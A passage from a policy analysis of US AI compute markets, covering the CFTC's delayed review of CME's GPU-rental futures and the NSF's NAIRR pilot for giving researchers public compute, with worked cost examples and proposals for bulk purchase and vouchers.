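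金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Financial Times and others, quotes two specialists who share these concerns. Andrawes Bahou, who runs Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indices built on short-term rentals were very likely to be manipulated, because those markets are small and their prices are cheap to move. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thought compute futures were useful in principle but worried about trades between related companies. Bahou's company is developing its own price indices, so he has a stake in the question, but his argument is still a good one, and Piskorski's point supports it.

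The businesses involved in CME's contracts are also connected. DRW backs Silicon Data and, according to 金融界, has decided to trade products that use its indices. Carmen Li runs both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange, which DRW's chief executive co-founded. The CFTC has good reason to ask how Silicon Data keeps its index calculations separate from the firms that would profit from them, though nothing suggests that anyone involved has interfered with an index.

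Possible safeguards include limits on how many contracts one trader can hold and agreements that let exchanges inspect the data behind an index. The CFTC asks whether an exchange should have to sign such an agreement with every provider and marketplace whose prices enter the index. This requirement would make manipulation easier to detect, but providers that keep their prices secret may refuse to sign.

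### Electricity, Kalshi and the comment letters

The most common reply to the doubts is that electricity, like GPU time, is hard to store, yet it has futures. The CFTC itself mentions electricity as a precedent, and Xing traces the electricity market from the opening of Nord Pool in 1993 to a mature trade in futures and options.

A commodity can have futures without being storable, as electricity does, but storage still affects the price. Buyers who expect rents to rise next spring can't buy GPU-hours now and hold them until then, so a futures price can move far from today's rent. Xing expects that when demand is uncertain and shortages are likely, buyers of AI futures will pay more than the rent they expect, as electricity buyers do. Hedging would then become more expensive at the times when small buyers want it.

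The comparison with electricity does less to answer the CFTC's other doubts. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, and Xing rates electricity as highly standardised but cloud computing as only moderately so. Xing's comparison includes bandwidth, which also cannot be stored but has no futures market.

Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the fairness of the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. A later report by 金融界 lists Kalshi only among companies planning one. Both reports could be right if Kalshi lets customers bet on GPU prices but has not yet launched a contract like CME's. If the products carry the same risk of manipulation, Duffy's complaint is reasonable, though the CFTC could respond by examining Kalshi more closely.

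Several companies asked the CFTC to work with its existing rules. Ornn wanted it to apply existing commodities law flexibly (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which favours crypto-style trading, supported the CFTC's existing case-by-case review (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*). It also proposed limits on positions and borrowing, and wanted the agency to allow more than one index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that trading could move offshore without a US market.

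Hyperliquid's group also wants perpetual futures, which never expire. The two sides make regular payments to each other that keep the contract's price close to the index. A company that rents GPUs continuously could keep one position open instead of buying a new contract every month. But a buyer would not know the size of the payments in advance, so a startup with one month of work to cover would do better with an ordinary future.

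These letters show that companies want to trade, and existing law may well be flexible enough. But the CFTC's main concern is whether a trustworthy index exists, and the letters offer much less evidence of that.

### Chips that age faster than their contracts

Unlike oil, which will be much the same in three years, an H100 will be an old chip by then. Xing puts the time between Nvidia's product generations at about 18 to 24 months. CME's first set of H100 contracts would have run to September 2029, about seven years after the chip went on sale. By that date, most customers and traders may have moved to newer chips. An H100 contract would be a poor hedge for a startup that needs the latest chip.

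CME could add a contract for each new chip, as it already plans to do for the B200. Each contract would need its own index and enough traders, and the old contract would lose traders. But ageing is also one of the main reasons to hedge. An owner who borrowed to buy H100s fears that newer chips will lower the H100s' rental price, and a three-year futures contract would protect against that. The objection is therefore much stronger for buyers than for owners.

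Xing instead proposes futures on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token contract does not have to specify a chip, and in Xing's simulations it cut the variation in an AI application company's computing costs by 62% to 78% when demand surged. But tokens also lose value over time. The price of a million output tokens from a GPT-4-level model fell from about $60 in early 2023 to under $1.50 two years later, and few customers will want the same model for long. Token futures would also do little for a lab that trains its own models, which rents GPUs rather than buying tokens.

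### No launch before 2027

The CFTC told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). CME therefore missed its 5 October launch date. The public comment period closed on 20 October with more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). Duffy said that month that he hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026).

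The CFTC then asked CME to accept a second delay. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to another 60 days, which extends the review to about 8 January 2027, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. CME had complained that Kalshi got ahead of it and wanted to prevent other exchanges from doing the same. 金融界 reported that the CFTC planned more meetings with index providers and did not want Wall Street to rush it. 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026) describes the extension as at least 60 days, so the review could last longer.

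Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval on 18 November. No regulated US exchange has yet opened trading in GPU rental futures, with the possible exception of Kalshi's product.

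## Public compute through the NAIRR

Short rentals and futures help only buyers who have a budget for compute. The NAIRR, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers without such a budget free computing power, models and data. Alongside its recommendation on the compute market, the Plan recommends that agencies work with technology companies to give researchers more resources through the pilot, and that they lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR operation that reaches more people.

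### How researchers get an allocation

The *NAIRR Program* page of ALCF, a federal computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists who may apply. Universities, non-profits and government agencies qualify, but startups and small businesses need a federal grant. The work must involve AI, everyone on the team must be in the United States, and the team must make its results public.

Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess under the process described in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers check that the project fits NSF's focus areas, such as open-source AI tools and AI security. They also judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the team needs all the compute it requested. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches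 the successful projects to machines, sometimes granting less than the team requested. Applicants hear back within three months, wait one to three more weeks for access, and must finish within a year.

Reviewers expect applicants to show how they calculated the amount of compute they request. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give an example of an excellent request, for 50,000 GPU-hours and another 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips. The applicants had timed an earlier training run and estimated how many runs each task would take. A team without such measurements can ask for a "start-up" allocation, which is not specifically for companies. It gives up to three months on one system, and the decision takes no more than two weeks.

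### Supply and requests

The compute comes from federally funded supercomputers and from company donations. The largest items with published amounts are these:

| Source | Amount | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five federally funded systems | 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation | Open to requests |
| Nvidia | $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud | On pause |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits | Open to requests |
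| Voltage Park | One million H100 GPU-hours | Open to requests |

NSF lists the donations, and Dahan and colleagues give their status. Amazon's and Google's clouds were also paused. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes the company as the programme's only neocloud partner. Its million GPU-hours would be enough to run 114 GPUs continuously for a year, or to complete 23 two-week runs on 128 GPUs.

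Researchers want far more than this. OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot, reported in *One Year In* in early 2025 that they had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours. The federal systems that Dahan and colleagues list contain about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs, many of them several years old. If all of them ran day and night for NAIRR users alone, they would supply about 30 million GPU-hours a year. In practice, some also serve other research programmes. Applicants pay nothing, so they have a reason to ask for a lot, but even half the hours they requested would exceed a year's supply from the federal GPUs.

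NSF says the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. Neither reports how many GPU-hours the pilot provided.

### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF is now making the NAIRR permanent by setting up an operations centre. It published the call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the Plan. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

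Bruch reports that the award is worth $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single portal for requests, coordinate the providers, and train and support users. It cannot spend the money on machines, according to Grantexec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre could therefore make the NAIRR easier to use without adding GPUs. More capacity may come from a large computing facility the Texas centre is building for NSF and the regional hubs NSF plans with state and local governments.

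NSF's own budget is less secure. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, but the White House requested $3.96 billion for 2027, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's briefing for a hearing on 22 July. At the lower figure, NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. Fewer labs would then have grant money to spend on GPUs, and more would probably turn to the NAIRR. Congress may refuse the cut, as it did the year before. The White House had then requested $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

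The NAIRR also lacks a law formally establishing it, which the CREATE AI Act would provide. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed the bill in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It was still pending on 14 January 2026, when the committee held a hearing on the Plan, for which it prepared the briefing *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Without such a law, the programme depends on NSF's annual budget and on donations that companies can stop.

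### A startup, a university group and a student

A market allocates compute by willingness to pay, so it helps buyers who have money but cannot make a multi-year commitment. Researchers who have no money may get compute from a grant programme instead, because it allocates by merit or policy. Few people fall entirely into either group.

Suppose a startup with $3 million from investors wants to do the two-week run on 128 GPUs next month. At $2.50 per GPU-hour the run costs $107,520, which the startup can afford, so a marketplace suits it well if machines are available. The NAIRR would probably turn it away unless it had a federal grant. Even if it qualified, it might have to wait over three months and then publish results it would rather keep secret. NSF wants the NAIRR's next phase to open "practical pathways" for startups, but this one can already pay for its compute.

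A university group that wants to do the same run has $20,000 for compute, which would buy 8,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the 43,008 it needs. A NAIRR grant could cover the full amount, since the request would be smaller than Michael and Middelkoop's example. But finding 128 GPUs in one place would be difficult. Two of the five newer federal systems have only 80 each, and the run would take up almost all of a third, which has 136. The group might do best to apply to the NAIRR for the main run and keep its $20,000 for a last experiment before a deadline, when it can't wait for reviewers.

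A student with no budget can't use a marketplace for serious work. Eight GPUs for an hour might cost $15 to $20, but a thesis experiment that takes 1,000 GPU-hours would cost $2,500. Through the NAIRR, the student could join a supervisor's project or take a course with its own allocation. Michael and Middelkoop give the example of a class of 150 students who each need 20 hours on at least half of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for a final project. A student working alone, without an address from an eligible institution, could not apply.

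Suppose a better market cuts the price by 20%, to $2.00 per GPU-hour. The startup saves $21,504 and the university group can buy 2,000 more GPU-hours, but the student still can't buy any.

### For and against public provision

The main argument for public provision is that research can be worth far more to society than to the person who does it. A lab that publishes a new training method or releases an open model may earn nothing from it, so what the lab can pay for compute is a poor measure of the work's value. NSF similarly says the NAIRR supports risky early research long before it is commercially viable. The rule that teams must share their results strengthens this argument, because the public gets those results in return for the GPUs it provides.

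One argument against allocation by committee is that it is slow and may lead to bad choices. Applicants for free GPU-hours need only persuade reviewers, so they have less reason than paying buyers to think hard about how many a project is worth. Priorities can also change with the government. GovExec reports that NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Those were research grants rather than NAIRR allocations, but NSF leads both.

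Companies that donate compute can influence which projects receive it, because every provider has a seat on the matching committee. Researchers who want only government resources can ask that companies not see their proposals. Donors also gain users who learn their products, and can withdraw when paying customers want the same GPUs.

Lambert's worry that the government would spread its GPUs too thinly applies here. The 1,360 newer federal GPUs could supply at most 11.9 million GPU-hours a year. Divided equally among 800 projects, each would get about 14,900, a third of the hours in the two-week run. NSF doesn't divide them equally, and many projects need much less, but every large grant leaves fewer hours for other projects.

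A larger budget, faster reviews or less reliance on donors could address most of these objections. Ending public provision would leave the student with nothing and the university group with a fifth of a training run. The objections are better reasons to exclude companies that can pay for their own compute than to end public provision.

### Ways to join the two

The Plan lists the NAIRR pilot as a partner in building the compute market but gives it no specific job. NSF could buy GPU time in bulk, on spot or forward terms, and divide it among researchers, but there is no public sign that it has tried this. The closest suggestion is Interconnect's guess that agencies might pool GPUs from several neoclouds, which was an interpretation of the Plan, not a detailed proposal. Voltage Park's donation shows that the NAIRR can distribute a neocloud's GPU time, but NSF did not buy that time.

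Bulk purchase would suit the problem well. Suppose NSF reserved 128 GPUs for a year at $2.00 per GPU-hour, for $2,242,560. That would cover 26 two-week runs at about $86,250 each, compared with $107,520 each at the short-term price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. NSF would save money if it filled at least 21 of the 26 slots, which should be easy because requests far exceed supply. The seller would get the long commitment that its lenders want, and researchers would get short runs. If NSF published what it paid, it would also add a reliable price to a market that has few. However, a lender may hesitate over a five-year contract with NSF because the White House wants to cut the agency's funding by more than half.

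Vouchers would let researchers choose the seller. The NAIRR already does part of this with Microsoft's credits, although they work only on Azure, and Michael and Middelkoop explain that applicants can state their needs in credits or dollars. It also offers CloudBank, an NSF-backed service for using commercial clouds, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. A voucher that researchers could spend at SF Compute or Compute Exchange would go further, but this idea is an inference from the Plan, and there is no known official proposal for it. Vouchers would also expose researchers to price changes. A $10 million fund buys 4 million GPU-hours at $2.50 per GPU-hour but only about 2.9 million at $3.50, and during a shortage the vouchers would help push prices up.

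Resale of unused allocations is also only an inference. Projects run late, so a team with a one-year limit may have hours left over. If researchers could sell those hours for cash, some would ask for more than they needed, and companies that donate hours would not want them to compete with their own sales. It would be safer for NSF to take back the unused hours, sell only those it had bought, and use the money for other projects. Researchers waiting for compute should usually get unused hours first, so resale would make sense mainly for hours about to expire.

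### Follow-up by NSF, NIST and OSTP

NSF has acted on both of the Plan's recommendations about the NAIRR itself. It has set up the operations centre and kept recruiting private partners. The House committee's January briefing also describes a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The briefing repeats the recommendation to improve the financial market for compute but lists no steps any agency has taken towards it.

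NSF, NIST and OSTP have taken no known public action on the compute market since July 2025, though they may have held private talks with exchanges or marketplaces. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, was the only witness at both House hearings, but none of the questions for him in either briefing is about the compute market.

NIST has the most obvious work to do. Marketplaces and futures exchanges both struggle to define comparable GPU-hours, and NIST could publish standard grades for networking, memory and reliability. But its main new AI spending under the Plan is for other work. The July briefing describes a request to raise the budget of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to $27 million, largely to evaluate AI models. The CFTC has done the most visible work of any federal agency on the compute market.
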